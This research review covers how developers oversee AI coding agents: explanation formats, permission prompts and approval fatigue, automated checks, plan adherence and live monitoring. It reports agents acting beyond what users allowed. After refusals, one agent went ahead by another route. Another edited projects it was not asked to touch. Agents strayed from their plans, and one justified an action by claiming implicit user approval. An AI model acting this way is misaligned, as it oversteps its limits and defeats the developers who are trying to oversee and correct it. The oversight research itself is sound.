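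The explanations in that study also averaged only about four steps. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls, and a complete list is hard to use. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, collected 32 failed runs of a coding agent and tested three ways of presenting them. Ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each received one failure as a raw trace, one as a raw trace plus an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one as a structured report with a diagram of the run, a stated cause and suggested fixes.

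| What people saw | Developers who identified the cause | Developers' time | Non-technical staff who identified the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 42% | 8.4 minutes | 18% |
| Raw trace and chatbot explanation | 68% | 5.2 minutes | 52% |
| Structured report | 89% | 3.0 minutes | 76% |

(The percentages are average accuracy scores.)

These differences are large, and the material was real output from a coding agent. But Joshi was testing his own system, and the structured report stated the cause, so the accuracy scores partly measure whether people could find it in the text. The software behind the report had categorized 26 of the 32 failures correctly. For the other six, a clear, confidently worded report would presumably have led readers to the wrong cause faster than a raw trace.

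Everyone in Joshi's study also knew that the agent had failed. A reviewer usually doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and this seems to change which format works. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, people used the agent's normal display, which listed each action with summaries in between. They found it wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. Ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to an order, but the basket contained only two.

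The second study replaced the full log with one of three shorter displays: a flowchart of what the agent did, a version organised around citations, or one organised around the task's requirements. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the requirements version. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The final study tested a new interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

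The flowchart's poor result seems to conflict with two other findings. In Joshi's study, 18 of the 20 participants volunteered that the diagrams were very helpful or essential. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that people understood a coding agent's run and diagnosed its errors better from an interactive diagram than from an ordinary terminal log. The results most likely differ because people were answering different questions. Someone looking for the point where a run went wrong needs a diagram of it, but someone deciding whether the result is right can mistake an orderly diagram for evidence. A team could therefore offer a diagram to whoever investigates a failure and leave it out of the case for merging.

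The source of an explanation's structure also matters. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, eight of them software engineers. They distrusted the summaries agents write about their own work, because the summaries gave little proof that the agents had done what they claimed. The users wanted views built from the recorded actions and their results. Such a view would also have served the participant with the two-item basket better.

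### What readers overlook

People find missing information harder to notice than wrong information. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral verdict on a scenario with a picture. Some explanations were sound, and in others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the explanations with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound ones. People who missed a planted error trusted the AI about as much as people who had read a sound explanation.

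Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common fault in explanations they had not altered, with omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the output they examined from six models. A reader can sensibly fill in some gaps, and moral verdicts leave more room for this than code does. But the sentence about the database tables had the same kind of fault. It left out that the agent had not looked at what the set-up routine did with the SQL, and it contained no contradiction for the developer to spot.

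Longer prose doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the writer may not notice the gap either. A fixed heading such as "Not run or not checked" might work better, since an empty space under it would at least look odd, but none of these studies tested one. A second model could also look for gaps, though Park and colleagues found a trade-off. A model asked in general terms whether an explanation contained an error caught 31% of omissions. Telling it to look specifically for omissions raised that to 90%, but it also raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

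Participants also flagged errors in more of the cautiously worded explanations (50.4%) than of those with confident wording, such as "clearly" and "without doubt" (40.5%). Wording barely changed their trust in the AI or their agreement with it. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so some of the difference may reflect fewer false alarms. Still, words like "clearly" give a code reviewer nothing to check, so a team loses nothing by telling its agent to leave them out.

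Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, also found that people overlook omissions when judging explanations of code. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals written accounts of how an AI had analysed some sales data, without showing them the code. They repeatedly warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list any they found and offered a bonus to the best performers. Participants caught no flaw consistently, and nobody noticed some of the flaws that could have led to bad business decisions. Many of these flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. Participants were more likely to notice faulty logic than something the AI had failed to do.

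A second survey of 18 people tested breaking the paragraphs into labelled steps, with and without two alternatives for each step. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when they read the original paragraphs, compared with eight of nine who read the labelled steps and four of nine who read the steps with alternatives.

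Still, on four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, and Virk and Liu think that seeing alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general. With nine people per version, it is hard to conclude more. The result suggests that a coding agent should offer alternatives only for decisions the reviewer can still change. For example, a rationale for creating the tables at start-up should mention the migration script as an alternative, but it needn't include other ways to write a loop.

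### A format for the code reviewer

For the database fix, an explanation along these lines would suit the evidence:

> **Purpose:** create the missing tables before the programs that need them start.
>
> **Change:** the start-up file now calls the existing set-up routine (two added lines).
>
> **For:** the routine contains SQL for every table named in the errors.
>
> **Against:** I have not run the routine or checked what SQL the loop at its top filters out.
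>
> **To check:** restarting the server and listing the tables would show whether they were created.

It takes well under a minute to read, and each line either refers to something in the code or gives the reviewer an instruction. The "against" line would have exposed the bug. An agent that had never opened the routine could not have written that line, but having to fill it in might have made the agent look at the routine. A second model could write the objection instead, as in the study by Palod and colleagues, and would have less reason to defend the change.

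Researchers have tried only some of these features on code, and no study shows whether they help reviewers catch more of an agent's mistakes.

| Feature | Tested on code? | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of reasons beside the diff | Yes | The AI's advice was always right |
| Explanations attached to particular lines | Yes | They raised trust, with no test of error detection |
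| Arguments against as well as for | No, on science questions | The drop in wrong answers accepted could be chance |
| A structured account in place of a raw trace | Yes, on failed runs of coding agents | People already knew that the run had failed |
| Short, plain steps | Only on explanations of hidden code; otherwise on arithmetic, facts and logic | No test with programmers who could see the code |
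| A separate line for what the agent did not check | No | No direct test on any material |

It is also unclear whether explanations should appear automatically or only when a reviewer opens them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on this, and on whether comments work better inside the code or in a chat panel. It recommends recording whether reviewers check the AI's output before acting on it, as well as which display they prefer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* leaves open whether traces, test logs or records of the agent's reasons improve the review of AI-written pull requests. Gao and colleagues propose testing their three levels of explanation again with a larger group, and making some of the AI's recommendations wrong.

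## Approving single actions

A permission prompt holds up an action until somebody answers, whereas a colleague can review a pull request hours later. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

Most approval prompts give the developer little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the usual prompt in a commercial product is a raw command on a single line. Products reserve more informative displays, such as diffs and written plans, for file edits and for approving a whole plan.

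### What the command leaves out

Suppose the agent working on the missing tables wants to run `python3 setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this command as an example of an uninformative prompt. It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. To judge it, the developer would have to read the script, find out which database the current settings point to, and check whether there is a recent backup. Doing this for every prompt would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Even clicking is a nuisance, and one practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

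A developer can fully understand a command and still miss a problem created by the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. Sending the file breaks the user's instruction only because of its contents, which the approval prompt doesn't show. A coding agent could similarly copy a password into a test log and later ask to attach the log to a public bug report.

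Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. If they do, clicking through routine prompts does little harm, because a dangerous command will still get their attention.

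### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which testers usually failed to notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

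The testers caught the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automated check on the same commands. The check blocked 937 (89%) and did no worse in longer sessions.

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other two figures in this table can be calculated from the totals.

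| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers were a poor backup for the automated check. They caught about 5% of the commands it missed, so having a tester review every command too would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits what developers call approval fatigue. After dozens of prompts in a row turn out to be harmless, a reviewer sees little point in reading the next one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that prompts beyond a reviewer's capacity make a system less safe, because they use up the attention the reviewer will need for the dangerous action.

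But fatigue within a session can't be the main reason the testers did badly, since about 83% of them approved the command even early on. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts without reading them, or not understood what the command did. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of those tested later, which may explain some of the decline.

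The testers also had little to lose. Their machines existed only for the study, so deleting everything on one was not obviously a mistake, and people might check a command more carefully if it could destroy their own work. The testers' experience is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. Anthropic published the results while justifying a new default, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad.

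Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The developers presumably cared about the code they were working on, but they chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

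The experiment's main limitation for this report is that it did not vary the explanation. It shows that people approve dangerous commands when prompts look the way they do now, but not whether a fuller rationale would have helped or the testers would have skipped that too.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. (In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.) Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Closer scrutiny probably explains part of the gap, but the two rates would differ even if people read prompts and plans with equal care.

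Most commands are harmless, so a careful developer should approve nearly all of them. A harmless plan can still be wrong for the project, and the developer can often tell because they know what they wanted. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to revise it before the agent starts work. Refusing a command interrupts a task under way, and the developer often has no better command to suggest.

A rejection rate doesn't show whether people reject the right things. If 10 of 1,000 commands are harmful, a developer who refuses those 10 and 20 harmless ones has a rejection rate of 3%, the same as a developer who refuses 30 harmless commands and approves every harmful one. The 39% for plans could also include many sound plans that developers rejected because they changed their minds. To measure how well people review requests, a team needs to know which requests were harmful, as Anthropic did in its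 experiment.

Still, people who review code carefully can be careless about approval prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers, the figure was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%), perhaps because the first group relied on watching the agent and interrupting it.

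The 97% also excludes every prompt that developers have turned off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node command, which in practice allows almost anything. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. A tool that learns from a developer's approvals could therefore turn a few careless ones into a permanent rule.

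### Testing more informative prompts

Hossain and colleagues did vary what people saw, giving each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer was asked to approve or refuse 12 actions by an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
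|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the full log, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons described the proposed action and the steps that led to it. For the invoices, the volunteer read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The sentence didn't label this a violation. The volunteer could compare it with the original instruction and open the log entries behind it.

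Harmful approvals fell by more than half between the shortest prompt and the fullest, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them better brought a further drop, but that could be due to chance, since the estimated effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people did no better with the organised version than with the log (each group approved seven of 30).

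The facts behind this improvement came from a record of what the agent had done, and the design deliberately ignored the agent's own account. This suggests that better evidence would improve an approval prompt more than a longer rationale would.

Volunteers rated their workload at 43 out of 100 with the fullest prompt, against 27 with the shortest, and they refused slightly more harmless actions. If harmful actions made up 1% of 1,000 requests and people behaved as they did in the study, the fullest prompt would stop about three more harmful actions than the shortest. It would also block about 58 more harmless ones and take nearly five more hours. The figure of 58 is uncertain because it extrapolates from a difference of only seven decisions. People who rarely saw a harmful request would probably also read less carefully than these volunteers, for whom half the requests were harmful.

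People also did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and payments. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action through a plain-language prompt blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

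Factors other than the plain language could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. These participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for actions they might want to stop, and the actions were easy to picture, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Their answers also depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport without being asked to, but only seven let it announce their trip in public.

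Another group in the same study saw only the 10 actions that a model had judged worth asking about, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, so removing most of the harmless prompts did not make them better at spotting actions that went too far. This doesn't rule out approval fatigue, since 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but it suggests that showing fewer prompts isn't enough by itself.

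Nobody has yet repeated Anthropic's experiment with different prompts for the same dangerous command. Wu and colleagues list as an open question whether previewing an action's effects would improve decisions or only increase confidence.

### What to put in a prompt

In the meantime, the evidence favours a prompt that states what the action will do, whether anyone can undo it, and how it relates to the request. For the database fix, it might look like this:

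> **Action:** run `setup.py` on the live orders database.  
> **Effect:** deletes four tables and replaces them with empty ones.  
> **Undo:** only from last night's backup, which would lose today's orders.  
> **Your request:** "Fix the missing tables error." You did not mention the live database.

The developer can read this in a few seconds and has an obvious reason to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend stating how to reverse an action because practitioners already consider this when deciding whether to approve it. Deleting a file that anyone can restore worries them much less than changing a system permanently. Quoting the request matters because an agent can stay within its technical permissions and still do more than the developer wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed other projects too.

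The software should fill in as much of this as it can from a trial run or its own records, because an agent that has misunderstood a script will also describe it wrongly. If the software can't establish the effect, the prompt should list it as unknown. Hossain and colleagues point out that the software has to check the command again if it changes after the developer approves it.

The agent's rationale should get the least space. Anthropic designed its automated check to read the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" couldn't influence its decision. The check did worse in tests when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Those tests added both at once and used a model as the reviewer, so they are only indirect evidence about human reviewers.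 But a developer in a hurry could fall for the same claim. One line on the action's purpose is still useful because the developer can compare it with the request.

The buttons on an approval prompt matter too. After an interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and went ahead another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. A prompt could therefore offer one button for refusing this command and another for ruling out any change to the live database. A button marked "always allow" should list what the developer would be allowing, especially if that includes every Python script on the machine.

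### Which actions still deserve a prompt

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue mainly by replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, in what it calls auto mode. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in this mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

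In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't inspect or control. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

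The net-benefit formula given earlier shows why routine prompts are hard to justify. Suppose that one command in 1,000 would waste 600 minutes, and that a developer catches 13.6% of these commands when prompted and none otherwise. Each prompt then saves about five seconds on average, less time than most people need to read and answer it. At the 5% detection rate of a long session, each prompt saves less than two seconds. The formula also doesn't account for developers paying less attention to later prompts after each one they answer.

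The result is very different for a change to a live database. If one such command in 50 is harmful and a mistake wastes 6,000 minutes, a prompt saves about 16 minutes. Even if an automated check has already screened the command and the developer adds as little as Anthropic's testers did, the prompt saves about 40 seconds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

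A prompt is also worthwhile when only the developer knows the answer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined when it introduced auto mode, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean the copies on their own machine, not the shared ones. A user who says "cancel my job" may not mean the job with the most similar name. The developer can immediately answer questions like these, which the check can only resolve by guesswork. But an ordinary edit inside the project folder rarely needs a prompt, because the developer can undo it and will see it in the diff.

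Banning some actions works better than asking for approval each time. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. Every attempt to read private information in the simulated day went beyond the task, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything the task required. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions and private messages. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A team that feels the same way about its passwords should block access to them in the settings, rather than rely on people to refuse each request even when they're tired.

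## Agreeing on a plan and following the work

A developer who turns off most permission prompts can still agree on a plan with the agent, watch it work, or simply review the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they do in practice. All but one of the developers used agents several times a week or more, and 12 worked at Microsoft, on separate teams.

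The researchers sorted what they heard into four kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | What it involves | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Settings, standing instructions and bans | A developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete |
| Planning together | Drafting a plan with the agent and splitting up the task | A developer wrote the key piece of code when the agent's plan kept missing the point |
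| Watching the run | Reading the log or reasoning, and stopping the agent if necessary | A developer glanced at the agent's actions to see whether they matched its comments |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reading the diff, running tests and asking for fixes | A developer read every line, because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked |

These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run. The developers talked most about reviewing afterwards and rarely watched a run. How closely they oversaw an agent also depended on the work. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another reviewed an agent's changes to an existing product more strictly than a colleague's code.

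### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe four shortcuts that developers take when they review finished work.

Some people treat the plan as a record of what the agent did. One developer read the plan and objected to anything they disliked, but said of the work that followed, "I don't care what it does in between."

Others take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer agreed on test cases with the agent and looked at the results first, because they were easier to review than the code. Another argued that if the tests were good enough, nobody would need to read the code.

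Developers also commonly skim code. Before sharing code, one developer looked over the name and inputs of each function and questioned any function that seemed unnecessary. This can catch a function nobody needs but would have missed the database bug.

Developers tend to trust the agent in areas they don't know. One read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided the code "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

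The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and nobody can check everything an agent does. But testing and skimming at least check the finished code. The agent writes its plan before that code exists, so a developer who reviews only the plan is relying on the agent to have followed it.

### What to put in a plan

A plan is still a good place for detailed reasons. It can be short even if the agent later makes a hundred tool calls, and the developer usually has to read it only once. The developer can also still change the approach easily. Asking for a migration script instead of start-up initialisation takes one sentence at this stage, but once the agent has written the code, the same correction takes another run and another review. Interviewees felt they had to reread everything after each fix in case the agent had changed something else.

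The net-benefit formula gives a sense of when the reasons are worth reading. Suppose a quarter of plans take the wrong approach, and two minutes spent reading the reasons raises the share that the developer catches from 40% to 70%. If correcting the approach later would take 40 minutes longer, the reasons save three minutes per plan on average, one more than they cost. If a late correction would take only five minutes longer, they save about 20 seconds, and the developer would do better to let the agent start. (These figures are illustrative.)

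For the missing tables, a useful plan might read:

> I plan to call the existing set-up routine from the start-up file, before the programs that need the tables start. No other file will change. I rejected a migration script because someone would have to run it on each new machine, but it would be better if the tables will change often. I am assuming that the routine, which I have not run, creates all the missing tables and that running it at every start does no harm. To check the change, I will restart the server with an empty test database and list the tables.

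The plan has to describe the approach specifically enough for the developer to see if it is wrong. One interviewee gave the example of planning a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might just add T to the route when the developer wanted a setting for the length of the break. The developer could notice this misunderstanding if the plan said "add T as a fixed stop", but not if it said "support a break at T".

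The plan should state what would make the rejected alternative the better choice. The developer may know something the agent can't learn from the code, such as that the tables will change every month. Interviewees asked for this kind of reason when it was missing, with questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?"

The assumptions matter most for this bug. The agent can check some of them by reading files before it presents the plan. If it still writes "I have not run it", the developer can tell the agent to look inside the routine first.

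Listing the files gives the developer something to compare with the diff later. It also shows whether the task is too big. Interviewees split large tasks into pieces that touched few files and that they could test separately, because small changes were easier to review and left the agent fewer decisions to make alone.

It is best to agree on a test before the agent writes any code, because an agent that chooses the test afterwards may choose one that its code happens to pass.

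No study has tested this list, and it's possible to plan too much. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they didn't always know how much guidance an agent needed, or when guiding it took more effort than the agent saved. One had started writing product requirements, a technical specification, an interface design and an implementation plan before any code, followed by a list of tasks that the model could "blindly follow". This takes a lot of work, and the agent may still not follow the list.

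### How closely agents follow their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether three relatively small open models follow the plans they write. Each model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary agent loop. The plan stayed in the model's context, but nothing forced the model to follow it. The tasks included SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between and ignoring any text in the plan that didn't describe an action.

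| Model | Runs that followed the plan in order | Problems solved without a plan | Problems solved with a plan | Problems solved when software enforced a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

For the last column, the software split the task into smaller goals and handed them out to be worked on separately. This was the best of four ways of enforcing a plan on these tasks, but it was chosen after the results were known, so the comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of enforcement. Simply giving the agent its own plan clearly helped only one of the three models.

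The models were less likely to follow longer plans. They followed 33% to 48% of plans with fewer than four steps, but only 4% to 16% of those with six or seven.

These figures probably overstate how far the agents strayed from their plans, because a single skipped or reordered step counts as a failure. An agent with a 75% chance of doing each step in its proper place would follow a five-step plan completely only 24% of the time. The measurement is also rough. Two people who judged 100 runs from a different set of tasks, in a simulated household, often disagreed about whether the agent had kept to its plan. Their agreement score was 0.35, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

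An agent should also sometimes depart from a plan, for example to repair a fault it finds in the set-up routine. A developer who reviews only the plan won't know about the repair, so this shortcut fails even when the agent acts sensibly.

Some interviewees also judged code quality by how good the plan looked. Oota and colleagues found little support for this in the household tasks. A second model gave DeepSeek's plans an average score of 2.84 out of 3, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks when it worked from those plans in the ordinary loop. Across all the methods tested, the correlation between a plan's score and success never exceeded 0.18. Scores can't predict much when nearly all of them are close to the maximum, and a developer who knows the project may judge plans better than a model does. Even so, a polished plan seems to be weak evidence that the work will succeed.

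An agent's actions match the thought it has just stated much more often than they match its plan. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 120 runs by three older agents, comprising 2,822 steps. In each step, the agent stated a thought and then acted. The action failed to match the thought in only 1.4% to 3.7% of steps, depending on the agent.

These mismatches were more common in runs that failed. For an agent called OpenHands, the rate was 1% in successful runs and 3.5% in failed ones, and for AutoCodeRover it was 0% and 4.8%. For RepairAgent, one of 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of 30 failed ones. In one case, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. As a result, a run that could have ended at step 6 continued to step 38.

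Bouzenia and Pradel note that this doesn't show that mismatches cause failure. A hard problem could cause both, and RepairAgent's failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones, which left more chances for mismatches. Even a low rate per step adds up over a run. OpenHands averaged 29 steps per run with an overall mismatch rate of 3.2%, or about one mismatch per run.

The two studies used different agents and tests, but their results are easy to reconcile. Each action can follow sensibly from the comment before it while the run as a whole moves away from what the developer approved. An agent might write "I'll look at how other files do this", then "I'll make them consistent", and end up editing five files that weren't in the plan. A developer who only checks each action against the comment before it would see nothing wrong.

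Reminding the agent of the plan seems to help. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent, using four models and eight variations of a plan. The agent solved more problems with the standard plan than without one, and periodic reminders improved results and reduced how often the agent violated the plan. A poor plan was worse than none, which is another reason for a developer to correct the plan before work starts. However, researchers gave the agent these plans, rather than having a developer work them out with it.

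A team could also use software to compare the plan with the record of the run. The software can list every changed file that the plan didn't mention and show whether the agreed check ran, without input from the agent. The agent could add a reason for each departure from the plan, though its explanation may contain the same kinds of error as any other final report.

### Watching the agent work

Most of the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues never deliberately read the agent's reasoning during a run. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were so small. One developer said an agent typically took a "few dozen seconds to a minute" to complete a task for production software. There is little point in reading a reasoning trace when the finished diff will appear that soon.

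The text was also not always reliable. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded so confident that they couldn't tell when. Developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One had noticed that the agent began doing things they hadn't asked for after 30 minutes to an hour.

Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed watched the agent's output, but a developer can do that without reading the reasoning behind it.

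When interviewees spotted a problem during a run, some found it easier to start again than to correct the agent. Two described correcting it midway as inefficient and unreliable. One said that even with the right information, "it doesn't get back on track", so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and restarted. Restarting is probably easier because it removes the failed approach from the conversation, where it would continue to influence the model.

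Restarting a task after an hour wastes much more time than restarting it after a minute, and it doesn't reverse changes the agent has already made to a database or another outside system. A written plan makes restarting easier, because the developer can correct the line that was wrong and reuse the rest in the new session.

The interviews therefore can't show whether live monitoring is worthwhile for long tasks. Only a few participants described runs of 15 to 25 minutes, either because they were building prototypes or because they were especially heavy users. Someone who delegates several hours of work would gain more from noticing a mistake early, but would also have far more text to read.

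An automated monitor could do some of that reading. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) presents LivePlan, which checks an agent's behaviour during a run and intervenes when it drifts. Without LivePlan, 78% of runs drifted on SWE-bench Verified and 86% on SWE-bench Pro, where the problems are harder and the runs longer. LivePlan reduced the rate of what the paper calls blocking drifts from 40% to 14% on Verified and from 56% to 34% on Pro. Some runs with LivePlan solved their problem despite departing from the agent's standard repair plan, so a monitor that alerted a human to every departure would raise many false alarms.

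### Showing where a change fits

Even a developer who watches closely may not see how a change affects the rest of the project. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses the term "agentic entropy" for the gradual drift of a codebase away from its intended design as agents make changes that work locally. In its example, a web application has a rule that all database queries must go through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by storing some results in memory. The agent does so, but gets those results by querying the database directly. The code passes its tests, the catalogue loads faster, and the query looks ordinary in the diff, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object.

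In the paper's proposed framework, a human first writes the project's design rules in a form that software can read. The system then records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results as the agent works. Finally, it turns this record into a diagram and marks any step whose stated purpose conflicts with a rule. In the example, it would mark the step where the agent wrote that it would query the database directly "for lower latency". Reviewers should also be able to reconstruct the main steps themselves. If they can't, the team should treat that as a warning that people are losing their understanding of the system.

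Nobody has yet tested the framework with users. Its warnings depend on the agent stating its intentions, so an agent that adds the query without comment might escape notice. For a rule this clear, a simple automated check on the code would be more reliable, because it could reject any database query outside the approved module. The recorded reasoning would then help mainly by showing whether the agent overlooked the rule or chose to ignore it.

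*Vibe-GUIDE* shows the project instead of the agent's reasoning. It displays a map beside the usual chat, with up to eight parts of the project labelled by what they do and arrows showing how they work together. A part blinks while the agent is reading or editing its files and stays highlighted after a change. The developer can click on a part to see details or request a change.

Its designers compared the full interface with a chat-only version in a study of 16 developers, with eight using each version. Everyone had 15 minutes for each of three tasks, which built on one another, and then took a test on how the project worked.

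| Measure (median) | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Time for the first task | 10.1 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Time for the second task | 10.3 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Time for the third task | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |
| Trust in the agent, out of 20 | 17 | 18 |

The map made little difference to overall understanding, but it may have changed what people understood. Each group earned 44 points on the features they had built. People with the map earned 37 of these for explaining how parts of the project were related, compared with 27 for the chat-only group. The chat-only group did better at naming exact locations in the code. Knowing the relationships is probably more useful for oversight, since anyone can search for a location. With eight people per group, though, the difference could be due to chance.

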